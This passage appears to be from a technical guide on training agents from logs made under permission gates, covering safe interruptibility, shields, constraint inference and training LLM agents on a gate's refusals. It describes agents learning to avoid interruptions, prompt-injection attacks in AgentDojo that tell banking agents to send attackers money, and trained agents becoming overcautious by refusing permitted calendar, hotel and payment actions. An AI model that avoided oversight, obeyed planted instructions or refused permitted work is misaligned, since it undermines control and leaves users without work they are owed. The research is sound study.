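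A developer can get the right behaviour in both the whisky and off-switch cases by deciding which changes to the agent's actions to treat as part of the environment. If Q-learning records the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, the random moves become a consequence of drinking, and the agent learns not to drink. For the off switch, Q-learning should record the executed action. This works only if the change depends on what the agent would do in the current state, and not on its policy in other states.

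The shop faces the same choice. If its payment system fails on 5% of refunds, the agent should plan for that, but if staff veto 5%, the shop may not want the agent to choose its earlier steps so as to avoid the veto. The developer can treat the two cases differently only if the log distinguishes failures from vetoes.

### Rare exceptions and absolute bans

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduced the idea that a learner should ignore some interventions. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts down the robot if it is outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, it has more reason to stay indoors.

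"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions do not stop it from learning to act as if it would never be interrupted again. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa lacks it. In the counterexample for Sarsa, a safe action earns 0.9 at every step. Another action earns 1 but leads to a state where a person may force the agent to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, repeating the safe action is worth 1.8. The other action is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if they happen at least half the time. With interruptions that frequent, Sarsa learns the safe action. A small change, equivalent to virtual Sarsa, makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

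These results require exceptions to the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong note that interrupting the agent every time in some situation can prevent it from learning the best policy. They therefore keep the probability of interruption below 1 and let it approach 1 over time. In one of their schedules, the agent's rate of random exploration and the chance of escaping an interruption can both be 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. With m possible actions, the probability that a given action is executed on that visit is at least

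(1/m) · (1/√n) · (1/√n) = 1/(m·n).

The sum of these probabilities grows without limit, so the agent eventually executes every action as often as needed, but this can take a long time. With two actions, the schedule guarantees each action an average of only about seven executions in the first million visits.

The convergence theorems of Langlois and Everitt similarly require every action to be executed infinitely often in every state. Langlois and Everitt warn that the usual remedy, having the agent occasionally act at random, does not guarantee this, because an intervention can also override the random actions. In their experiment with the supervisor, the agent could exploit the flaw in reality whenever the simulated policy happened to behave properly, so the learners probably got the experience they needed.

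Neither paper covers fixed logs, but the effect of an absolute ban follows from the update rule. If the reviewer replaces every $120 refund, instead of half of them, Q-learning never corrects its value for that refund, which leads to the extrapolation error described earlier. With values stored in a table, it will propose $90 if the $120 refund's starting value was 0, and $120 if it was 1. So the finding that Q-learning ignores interventions does not mean that it can use a log made under a ban to recover the policy that would be best without the ban.

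A log made under a ban can still answer two narrower questions if it covers the relevant actions:

- **What is the best policy within the limits?** For Q-learning with forbidden actions removed, Krasowski and colleagues take the maximum only over the actions permitted in the next state. This needs a record of what was permitted there.
- **What happens if the agent proposes a given action under the current gate?** The log can contain thousands of proposals to refund $120 even though nobody paid one. A learner that credits the proposal can estimate its value from them, but the estimate holds only for that gate.

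Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the rows with interventions is also likely to introduce bias. If the shop deleted every conversation in which the gate intervened, the remaining claims above $50 would be the ones where the agent did not propose a large refund, and those customers may differ from the rest.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues sort guards that guarantee safety into three types. Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Replacement swaps a forbidden proposal for a permitted action, which may be random or a fixed fallback. Projection swaps a forbidden proposal for the nearest permitted action, so if refunds are limited to $50, a proposed refund of $120 becomes a refund of $50.

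The three types also produce different logs. Projection would fill the shop's log with refunds of exactly $50, and a fixed fallback would fill it with hand-overs. Random replacement executes actions from across the full range the gate permits, which should make the log more useful for evaluating other policies within the limits, but some customers get an arbitrary response.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small flying robot, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. All three types of method prevented every safety violation. On the robot task, which showed the differences more clearly, random replacement earned the highest average reward.

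Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Its reward also beat the average of agents that had no guard. Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement often produces actions the agent would rarely have chosen, which is a problem for algorithms that assume their data come from their current policy. They recommend storing executed actions only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's behaviour.

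The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead recommends that the part of the algorithm that estimates values learn from the executed action, and not only from the unsafe proposal. The two recommendations serve different purposes. Krasowski and colleagues measured how well agents performed with the guard in place, where knowing the value of a proposal is useful. But a developer who expects to change the guard needs to know what each executed action did.

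#### When different proposals have the same result

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares crediting the proposed action, which treats the guard as part of the environment, with crediting the executed action, which treats the guard as part of the policy. It proves that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same either way. In practice, both approaches suffer from action aliasing, where the guard turns several different proposals into the same action.

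For example, a projecting gate would turn proposals of $60, $120 and $320 into the same $50 refund, with the same reward. A learner that credits the reward to the proposal cannot learn that $60 was closest to the limit. A learner that credits the executed action avoids this problem, but its value estimates for forbidden actions are meaningless. It also gets no signal about how to improve a forbidden proposal, because changing $320 to $120 leaves the executed refund unchanged.

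The usual remedy when the guard is part of the environment is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

h = w · (proposed action − executed action)²,

where w sets its strength. The penalty is 100w for a proposed refund of $60 and 4,900w for one of $120, so the learner can tell which proposal to prefer. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which such penalties often did better than constant ones or none, and a 2025 experiment with real quadrotors that confirmed it. In their own tests, aliasing did more damage when the guard was part of the policy. With suitable remedies, though, that approach matched or beat the other across a range of tasks.

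The agents in these comparisons learned while acting, and Krasowski and colleagues leave advice about learning from fixed logs to future research. Their reasoning suggests that an offline learner should usually attribute outcomes to the executed actions, since its data always come from another policy, but nobody has tested this in their benchmark.

### Removing the guard after training

An agent that performs well behind a guard may still depend on it. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss whether to punish a blocked proposal or give it the reward of the action that replaced it, and conclude that the guard must stay on after training in both cases. Punishment does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, and sharing the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid them. In a demonstration by Markgraf and colleagues, an agent learned from its proposals without a penalty, and the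 guard had to correct them every time because they never moved into the safe region.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) measured what happens when a mask is removed. The agents played a simple strategy game of at most 200 steps, in which they selected a unit on a map and told it to gather resources. Usually only two units were valid choices, so a random choice was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% of the time on the largest. The researchers trained the agents with a mask that hid invalid units, then tested them without it.

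| Map size | Score with the mask | Score without it | Invalid units selected per game without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

These are averages over four training runs. Huang and Ontañón note that the agents still behaved usefully to some extent. But an invalid choice in this game only wastes a step, whereas a forbidden refund would cost the shop money, so the fall in the score may understate the danger of removing a permission limit.

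The decline follows from how a mask works. The network gives each action a score z, and the action's probability is proportional to e^z. The mask replaces the scores of forbidden actions with a very large negative number, which brings their probabilities close to zero. It also stops training from adjusting the original scores of those actions.

Suppose four actions start with a score of 1 and one of them is forbidden. Training raises the best permitted action to 3 and lowers the other two to 0, while the forbidden action stays at 1. The agent takes the best action 91% of the time with the mask, but if the mask is removed, it takes the forbidden action 11% of the time. If there were 100 forbidden actions at that score, it would take one of them 92% of the time without the mask. In a real network, training on permitted actions can also shift the forbidden scores, because the same weights produce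 both.

Huang and Ontañón also trained agents with penalties for invalid actions instead of a mask. On the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 got the full score and made almost no invalid choices. On the larger maps, the penalised agents scored 1 or less whatever the penalty, even though most of them had learned to avoid invalid units. Penalties probably did better in Krasowski and colleagues' tests because a guard replaced each unsafe action with a safe one, so the agent kept making progress and earning rewards.

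### What to keep in the log

A developer may not know in advance which of these methods a later learner will use, or whether the shop will change its gate. Five fields keep the options open:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Refund $120 | Shows what the agent might do without the gate |
| Verdict | Replaced | Separates interventions from technical failures |
| Rule | Refunds above $50 go to staff, version 3 | Shows what was permitted and which gate the data describe |
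| Executed action | Hand over to staff | Gets the credit when the question is what an action does |
| Outcome | New coat sent, reward 1 | Supplies the reward for every method |

The log should include the full arguments of both the proposed action and the executed one. The Cowork format described earlier omits them, so a learner could not compute the size of a correction from it. If the gate chooses replacements at random, the log should also include their probabilities, which are needed for importance weighting.

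The log should record the reward separately from any penalty. If it contains only a reward of 0.7, a later developer can't tell whether the case went moderately well or went perfectly and then lost 0.3 for an intervention. If it contains the original reward and the verdict, the developer can apply a penalty of any size, or none.

Someone may also need to label the outcome later. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, store disastrous combinations of state and action in a shared table, which a shield uses to stop every agent from repeating them. They assume the agent learns which action was to blame, but acknowledge that this can be hard. In their example, once an agent enters a chain of states, every available action leads to disaster. The mistake was entering the chain, but the damage appears in the log only at the end. If the shop discovers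 a month after a refund that the claim was fraudulent, it should attach that finding to the step where the agent or a staff member accepted the claim, which may be well before the payment.

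## Learning the limits from refusals and from absent actions

Developers may need to infer a permission limit from the log if they don't have the gate's code, as when the log comes from someone else's agent, or if part of the limit is an unwritten habit of the reviewers. Even developers who can read the rule may want the agent to learn it, so that it wastes fewer steps on proposals that the gate refuses. A learner has two kinds of evidence about the limit: actions that never appear in the log, and proposals that the log marks as refused.

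### Inferring a rule from what is missing

Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from recordings of agents that did a task well. If an agent never took an action that would have increased its reward, the inference is that a constraint prevented it.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) applies this idea to robots that look for the most efficient route to a goal. For each recorded route, a program samples more efficient routes between the same two points. Every place on the recorded route must be permitted, and each sampled route must pass through at least one forbidden place. A solver then finds forbidden areas that satisfy both requirements.

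In one test, a U-shaped area is forbidden on a grid of 25 squares, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden areas. Four recorded routes narrow these to 256, and considering the better routes that the agent did not take narrows them to three, which differ only in two squares. More recordings would not reduce the three to one, because no task has a better route that passes through just one of those two squares.

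Chou and colleagues also prove that only the outer edge of a forbidden area can be learned with certainty. Any route into the middle crosses the edge first, so a ban on the edge is enough to explain why the agent never went further in. If the agent in the shop never opens the page with customers' bank details, for example, the log can't show whether changing those details is also forbidden.

To infer more, the learner has to assume what form the rule takes, as *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) does. If the shop's rule is a single maximum amount, evidence that it bans $210 refunds is also evidence that it bans $320 refunds. This inference can be wrong if the rule also depends on the age of the customer's account.

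### The most likely set of bans

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank possible rules by how well they explain the log. They assume that an agent chooses trajectories with high rewards more often. If C is the set of bans, the probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ|C) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z(C) if C permits ξ, and 0 otherwise.

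Here β measures how consistently the agent pursues reward, and Z(C) is the sum of e^(βR) over all permitted trajectories. Adding a ban makes Z(C) smaller, which raises the probability of every trajectory still permitted. The best set of bans therefore rules out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything in the log.

Suppose the model predicts that, without limits, the shop's agent would refund a broken $320 desk in 50% of cases and send the customer a repair guide in 1%. A log of 20 such cases contains neither action. If refunds were banned, each recorded action would be twice as likely, so the whole log would be 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. A ban on the repair guide would make the log only 1.2 times as likely.

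The result depends heavily on the assumed 50% refund rate. Suppose the agent's instructions told it to pass large claims to staff, so that it would have refunded only 1% of these desks even without a gate. A log of 20 cases would then contain no refunds 82% of the time, so their absence would be almost no evidence of a ban. The learner would still report overwhelming evidence of one, because its model of the agent assumes the 50% rate.

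This premise is especially doubtful for language-model agents. They pass over good actions because of their instructions, their training or mistakes, and few developers could say how often an agent would have taken an action that its software never allowed.

#### Too many bans

Banning anything absent from the log raises the likelihood at least a little. Scobee and Sastry point out that a learner free to choose any set of bans will therefore ban everything it has not seen. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a remedy that penalises each ban. In the desk example, banning the refund adds 13.9 to the natural logarithm of the likelihood, and banning the repair guide adds 0.2. With a penalty of 1 per ban, the learner would ban only the refund.

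Scobee and Sastry instead add one ban at a time, starting with the one that removes the most expected behaviour, and stop when another ban would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded behaviour. In a test on a simulated grid with 100 recorded routes, the method found every real ban except one, on a diagonal move away from the goal that the agent would rarely have made anyway. The method produced more false bans when it stopped later and fewer when it had longer logs.

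In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three free squares as forbidden. Here the researchers had a good basis for predicting how people would walk without the obstacle, because they had recorded walks across the empty floor. The shop could get a similar baseline by running its agent in a simulated shop with no gate.

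The method also requires that no recorded trajectory breaks the rule. If the log contains one $320 refund that staff made through the agent's account, the learner can't infer a ban on such refunds.

### When the rule can be identified

Even a perfect record of behaviour can fit several rules. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same recordings. An agent that never pays more than $200 might be unable to, or its training might have penalised large payments. Most methods therefore assume that the rewards are known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour.

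Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show what follows from these assumptions. They aim to recover all the constraints that fit, instead of choosing one, and prove that each action falls into one of three groups:

| Did the expert take the action? | Would it have earned more? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Permitted |
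| No | Yes | Forbidden |
| No | No | No ban needed to explain its absence |

The proof requires either an absolute ban or, if the rule only limits total cost, an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation.

The second column is a problem for a log made under permission limits. To conclude that a $320 refund was forbidden, the learner must know that it would have earned more than what the agent did instead, and the log doesn't contain that value. In robot navigation, the learner can calculate the missing value from geometry, because a route's length can be worked out even if no robot took it. The shop can't similarly calculate how a customer would have responded.

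#### Using several tasks

Data from different tasks can rule out many false bans. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) describe learning as a game between two players. One looks for policies that earn high rewards, and the other looks for a constraint that penalises those policies more than it penalises the expert's. When several tasks share limits, the constraint has to fit the experts' behaviour in all of them.

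The test used a simulated maze where an agent could pass through walls for a penalty. With data from one of ten tasks, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. With data from all ten, it approximately recovered the maze. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them did not work.

Recovering the exact rule takes much more. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many independent expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, provided each expert could have earned more reward by breaking the rule. A grid of 25 squares with four moves would need 100 policies. They consider exact recovery too ambitious for realistic problems, and prove instead that, given enough training tasks, the learned policies are on average about as safe as the experts' on new tasks of the same kind. A learned policy could still fail seriously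 on a rare task without changing that average much.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) presents a more cautious method, which doesn't need to know the experts' rewards and comes with a proof of safety. Kim and colleagues object that the method treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe, so the learner is limited to mixtures of what the experts did and may perform badly on a new task.

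Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn constraints from safe recordings alone. They train a model of how the environment responds, use it to generate slight variations on the recorded trajectories that would have earned more reward, and treat these as examples of forbidden behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, their method learned safer policies from less data than earlier methods for fixed logs.

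The method uses a standard condition for an optimal trajectory under constraints:

λ_t · c(s_t,a_t) = 0,

where c is negative inside the permitted region and zero at its edge, and λ_t measures how strongly the constraint holds back the reward at step t. Wherever the agent stays clear of the edge, λ_t is zero, so a log of $20 refunds says nothing about a $200 limit. The method also assumes that the experts were close to optimal and, in its main version, that the rewards are known.

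A researcher who can request new recordings can choose tasks that bring the agent close to the limit, as *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) proposes.

### Training an agent on the gate's verdicts

A recorded refusal shows what the agent would have done, because the agent proposed it. The learner still has to work out which other proposals the gate would refuse.

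*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) uses a gate's verdicts to train the agent that the gate guards. The experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the emails and files the agents read. For example, an attacker might use a planted note to tell a banking agent to send them money.

The gate is a set of rules that software compiled from a one-page security policy for each area. Before every tool call, it lists the facts in the conversation, keeping what the user wrote separate from what the agent read. One banking rule refuses a payment if the user never named the recipient and the recipient doesn't appear in the account history. The gate always returns the same verdict for the same conversation, so Yu could replay stored trajectories through it without running the tools again.

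The training has four steps:

1. The agent, a language model called Qwen3-8B, attempts the training tasks several times with the gate switched off. This produced 2,351 trajectories.
2. The gate replays each trajectory and counts the calls it would have refused. The benchmark records whether the agent completed the task.
3. The positive examples are trajectories that completed the task with no refused calls. Yu trained the model to imitate 158 of them.
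4. Each positive example is paired with a trajectory from the same task that contains a refused call. Yu cut this negative example immediately after the agent's turn that made the first such call, then trained the model to prefer the positive example. There were 113 pairs.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, a standard training method. For a positive trajectory y⁺ and a negative one y⁻, it minimises

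−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]),

where π_ref is the model after step 3, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the training responds to changes from π_ref. The loss falls when the positive trajectory becomes more likely relative to the negative one. The cut makes the refused call the last thing in the negative example, so the training doesn't also penalise whatever the agent did afterwards.

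Yu's agent carried out its forbidden calls in a simulator. In a log made with the gate on, a refusal would follow each forbidden call, but the cut would remove that refusal. The shop could therefore try the same method on its own log if it also had compliant successes on the same kinds of task.

#### What the verdicts added

Yu tested the trained agents on tasks held out from training, with the gate off. He also trained agents with other kinds of negative examples to find out whether the verdicts mattered.

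| Training | Negatives with a refused call | Trajectories with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Imitation of compliant successes only | – | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Failures without violations as negatives | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Successful attacks as negatives | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Arbitrary failures as negatives | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
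| Trajectories the gate rejected as negatives | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

The trained agent committed fewer violations when more of its negative examples contained a refused call. Preference training alone did not help, since training on failures without violations left the violation rate at 31.9%. That comparison had only 73 pairs, but the number of pairs doesn't explain the gap, because Yu reduced the rate to 6.2% with 73 of the gate's negatives.

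Where the cut is made seems to matter less. In the same training run, cutting the gate's negatives at a random turn gave a violation rate of 16.9%, compared with 9.2% for cutting them at the refused call. On the tasks that every agent finished without a technical error, the 95% range for the difference is 0 to 17 percentage points.

These ranges are wide because the test had only 23 user tasks, each combined with several attacks. The same gate chose the training examples and counted the violations, so the agent may partly have learned the gate's quirks. The fall in successful attacks is more independent evidence because the benchmark measures it separately, but Yu designed some of the policies and checks with the benchmark's attacks in mind.

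#### Transfer to new tasks

Training also reduced violations from 37.7% to 11.0% under a style of attack that it had not included. Yu also trained an agent only on banking and travel tasks and tested it on office tasks, which have their own rules. Violations fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% for an agent trained on all three areas.

Most of this transfer came from two tools that the office tasks share with travel. The share of trajectories with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero, and the share with a forbidden calendar entry fell from 22.6% to 8.3%. Neither training area includes file deletion, and the share of trajectories with a forbidden deletion rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. If the agent had learned the general rule against acting on targets that the user never named, forbidden deletions should have fallen too.

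With the gate switched back on, it intervened in 8.8% of the trained agent's trajectories, compared with 39.2% before training. Yu recommends keeping the gate, since the agent still proposes some forbidden calls. The fall in interventions doesn't show whether the agent learned which payments the rules allow or just makes hardly any payments.

### A guarded action needs both kinds of example

To learn where a limit lies, the agent needs examples of the same guarded action in permitted and forbidden contexts. Suppose the shop's negative examples contain 100 refused refunds above $200, and its positive examples contain no refunds at all. An agent that pays refunds only up to $200 and an agent that never pays any would both avoid every negative example, so the data gives no reason to prefer the first.

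Yu calls this an identifiability condition and counted how often each tool appeared in compliant trajectories. The calls below are per 100 trajectories, before and after training:

| Tool | Guarded? | Refused calls | Allowed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send money (banking) | Yes | 91.1 → 0 | 24.4 → 2.2 |
| Create calendar event (travel) | Yes | 21.4 → 0 | 16.7 → 0 |
| Create file (office) | No | 0 → 0 | 8.4 → 8.0 |
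| Append to file (office) | No | 0 → 0 | 9.0 → 8.0 |

The compliant trajectories contained no permitted use of the tool for sending money, and the trained agent almost stopped using it. Its use of the two unguarded tools hardly changed. The fall in allowed payments overstates the loss of legitimate payments, because the gate had also allowed some attacker-requested payments to recipients already in the account history. Success on banking tasks that required a change to the account stayed at 25%.

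The calendar tool did more damage. Success on travel tasks that required a change fell from 64.3% (9 of 14 runs) to zero, because both held-out tasks of this kind needed a calendar event. The sample is small, with two tasks each run with seven attacks. Despite this drop, the average over all three areas barely changed, from 21.5% to 21.1%, because the agent improved on office tasks.

The calendar tool had 25 permitted uses in a pool of 3,345 training runs, so having both permitted and negative examples isn't enough. Yu tried to fix this by limiting each tool's negative examples to twice its permitted uses. The share of tasks completed rose to 43.9%, with violations at 11.0%, but the gain came from office tasks, and the agent still completed no travel task that required a change.

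One possible reason is that the permitted and forbidden examples differed in too many ways. If all the shop's permitted refunds were for lamps and all the refused ones for desks, an agent could learn never to refund a desk. Counting the examples wouldn't reveal this mistake, but adding a permitted and a refused refund for the same desk would correct it.

#### Forty-one matched contexts

Yu tested this more directly with 41 conversations. Each stopped at a point where the agent could call a guarded tool with either a permitted or a forbidden target, such as the recipient the user named or one an attacker had planted in the conversation. The agent then took its next turn.

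| Agent | Permitted target | Forbidden target | No guarded call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 8 | 23 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 10 | 0 | 31 |
| Smaller model before training | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| Smaller model after training | 10 | 0 | 31 |

These counts follow from Yu's percentages. The larger model stopped choosing forbidden targets, but in most of the affected conversations it made no guarded call at all, not even the permitted one. Its ten permitted calls were all payments or emails, so it had learned to distinguish permitted from forbidden targets for those tools. It never reserved a hotel or created a calendar event, even when permitted.

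Thirteen of the conversations also appeared in the larger model's negative examples, which makes its result less convincing. The smaller model had no such overlap and also chose no forbidden targets. Cutting the negatives at a random turn reduced the larger model's permitted calls from ten to seven, which weakly suggests that a precise cut helps preserve permitted uses.

Avoidance was most extreme on an airline benchmark, a successor to τ-bench. After preference training there, the agent made no changes to the database in 60 simulated conversations. It committed no violations and still completed 31.7% of the tasks, up from 21.7% before any training. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because some of its earlier training data came from the test tasks. But a developer who looked only at violations and completed tasks could have mistaken this agent for an improvement.

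#### When the gate is wrong

A mistake in the gate can also remove examples of permitted actions. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained the account number. The gate refused this legitimate payment because the user had not typed the number. Such payments would have been the only positive examples of the payment tool in the training data, so the error left only refused uses.

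Yu found 71 successful training trajectories that contained a refused call. In 26 of them, the gate had refused the change the user had requested. The gate also refused a travel request to "add an event" because "add" was not on its list of words that indicate a request for a change.

Yu recommends replaying the original agent's successful runs through the gate before training, to look for requested changes that the gate would refuse. In the experiments, he trained with the faulty rules unchanged. This check can't find the opposite error, where the gate allows something it should refuse, because such calls leave no refusal to inspect.

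#### Refusals that give a reason

Preference training on whole trajectories uses little of the information available from the gate. It leaves out which rule the call failed and what would have made the call acceptable.

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining a refusal helps an agent during a run. When the gate refuses a call, it can return the rule that the call broke and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. With this feedback, agents repeated fewer blocked calls than with a bare refusal and recovered 48 actions instead of 34. Task success rose for four of the five models.

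Their software can also search for a nearby call that the policy permits. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70, the software might suggest 40 instead. The software found a permitted edit for 88 of the 252 calls that the gate had refused because of their arguments. These pairs could supply the missing contrast for training, since the refused and permitted calls come from the same conversation and differ in little besides the edited arguments. Sankar and colleagues did not train models on the pairs.

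### Learning from a history of refusals

An agent can also use past refusals without a change to its weights. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, gave language models records of refused actions and asked them to write one general sentence describing what to avoid. The models then read this sentence before choosing actions in new tasks, where the forbidden actions had names that were not in the records. Most choices involved a robot, such as whether to force a lock.

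The table gives the share of choices in which each model proposed a forbidden action:

| What the model read | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Its own sentence | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| A rule written by a person | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| A sentence from shuffled records | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| A sentence from a different kind of ban | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

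All three models made forbidden proposals less often, but the test had only seven held-out tasks. Comparing results task by task gave p-values of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.50, all well above the usual threshold of 0.05. A standard test of this type gives 0.25 if, for example, three tasks improve and the other four stay the same. Counting every repeated run as separate evidence gives much smaller p-values, but Qin and colleagues reject that calculation because repeated runs of one task are not independent.

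The shuffled records contained the same refused actions, but each came with a reason taken from another refusal. With these records, the results were equally good for Mistral and better for the other two models. This suggests that the models had not learned a rule from the reasons, because shuffling should then have made the results worse. Qwen's sentence also contains little of a specific rule. Its warning against actions that "could cause harm or violate safety protocols" applies to almost anything risky.

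Some results suggest the opposite. Qwen's rate was 0.05 when it was told which action the gate had refused and 0.23 when it was told only that the gate had refused something, although the difference was not significant across tasks (p = 0.068). In a version with software tasks, Mistral's own sentence cut forbidden proposals from 0.14 to zero, while shuffled records did not help. The other two models already rarely broke the rules in that version, so they provide little evidence.

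#### Permitted actions that look forbidden

Qin and colleagues then tested directly for excessive caution. For each kind of forbidden action, they added a permitted one that looked similar. For example, they paired forcing through a code change that had failed its tests with merging an approved one, and reading a secret password with reading a public settings file. They registered in advance their prediction that a model that had learned a specific rule would avoid the forbidden actions and still take the permitted ones, and would do so better than a model told simply to be careful.

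The prediction failed. Mistral's own sentence reduced forbidden choices from 0.86 to 0.11, but the model also avoided 26% of the permitted actions, compared with none under the general warning. For the other two small models, the learned sentence and the general warning had indistinguishable effects.

Two larger commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made no mistakes of either kind, even without a warning. Testing whether such models can learn a new rule from refusals would therefore require harder tasks. Qin and colleagues' gate still checks every action, so they do not rely on the learned sentence for safety.

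### Distinguishing a rule from caution

An agent that has learned a rule changes its behaviour only where the rule applies, while an agent that has become more cautious also avoids permitted actions that resemble forbidden ones. To tell these apart, a test needs to measure separately how often the agent takes the action when it is forbidden and when it is permitted.

Suppose the shop writes 100 pairs of refund requests in which the full refund is the right response to the customer. In each pair, the gate's rule permits one refund and forbids the other. The results for three agents might be:

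| Agent | Proposes the permitted refund | Proposes the forbidden refund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Learned caution | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Learned the rule | 88 | 3 | 85 |

The cautious agent is worse than even the untrained agent at distinguishing permitted from forbidden refunds, yet it ranks best if agents are judged by refusals alone, because it has none.

The two requests in a pair should differ only in the fact that decides the verdict. One pair might be requests for $195 and $205 for the same chair. Another might be two requests for $150, one with a staff member's approval and one without. If the forbidden requests also sound angrier or concern different products, an agent can pass by reacting to the tone or the product. The correct answers should come from a person who knows the purpose of the rule, because answers copied from a faulty gate would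 reward the agent for repeating the gate's mistakes.

The shop should also report results for each tool separately. Yu's average over all areas hid the loss of the calendar tool, and his agent distinguished targets for payments and emails but not for hotels. Testing the agent on a guarded tool that was absent from training would show whether it can apply the rule more widely. The shop should test two other agents for comparison, one that has only been told to be careful and one trained on refusals with shuffled reasons. If either does as well as the agent trained on the real records, there is no evidence that those records taught it a rule.

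A convincing test needs more cases than these experiments had. Yu's trained agent chose no forbidden target in 41 conversations, but if the conversations were independent, the true rate of forbidden choices could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 conversations with no forbidden choices. The test would also need a similar number of permitted cases to show that the agent still does its job.

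## How language-model agents behave outside the conditions they were trained in

Suppose the shop trains a language model on its successful conversations and then raises the refund limit from $200 to $400. No logged conversation took place under the new limit, so the model has no example of how to handle a refund request for a $320 desk under that limit. It will instead rely on habits from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text before any developer trains it for a particular job.

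Further training on logged successes, called fine-tuning, minimises

−Σ_i log π(a_i|s_i),

where the sum covers the actions in the log. Raising the probability of one action in a state lowers the total probability of the others, so fine-tuning does discourage unlogged actions in the states it covers. But an agent's state includes its instructions and its list of tools. Changing the limit changes the instructions, and the sum has no term for the resulting state.

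Two models can therefore fit the log equally well and then act differently. One might learn to hand over every refund above $200, and the other to hand over every refund above the limit in its instructions. After the change, the first hands over the $320 desk refund and the second pays it. A log covering periods with different limits would distinguish the two models, provided the instructions stated the limit each time.

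A model that has read thousands of company policies may well learn the second rule. That is an advantage over the tables and small networks that made the extrapolation error described earlier. But pretraining text also describes how people get round spending limits, and the shop hasn't checked which habit the model will show.

### What success filtering leaves out

Success filtering can also work without changing the model's weights. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025), an agent attempts a series of training tasks, and each success goes into a database. Before every later decision, the software finds the most similar past runs and adds them to the model's prompt as examples.

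On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, this raised the success rate from 73% to 89%. The gains were smaller on a crafting game (55% to 64%) and on database queries (75% to 79%). They were about as large as those from giving the original agent two or three attempts at each task.

Sarukkai and colleagues discard failed runs because it is hard to tell which steps were mistakes. Some successful runs also contain bad decisions and cause failures when the agent copies them. They therefore score each run by the share of its uses as an example that occurred in successful tasks. A run used eight times in one successful task and twice in one failed task scores 0.8. Choosing examples by this score and repeatedly replacing the worst database of runs with a copy of the best raised success on ALFWorld to 93%.

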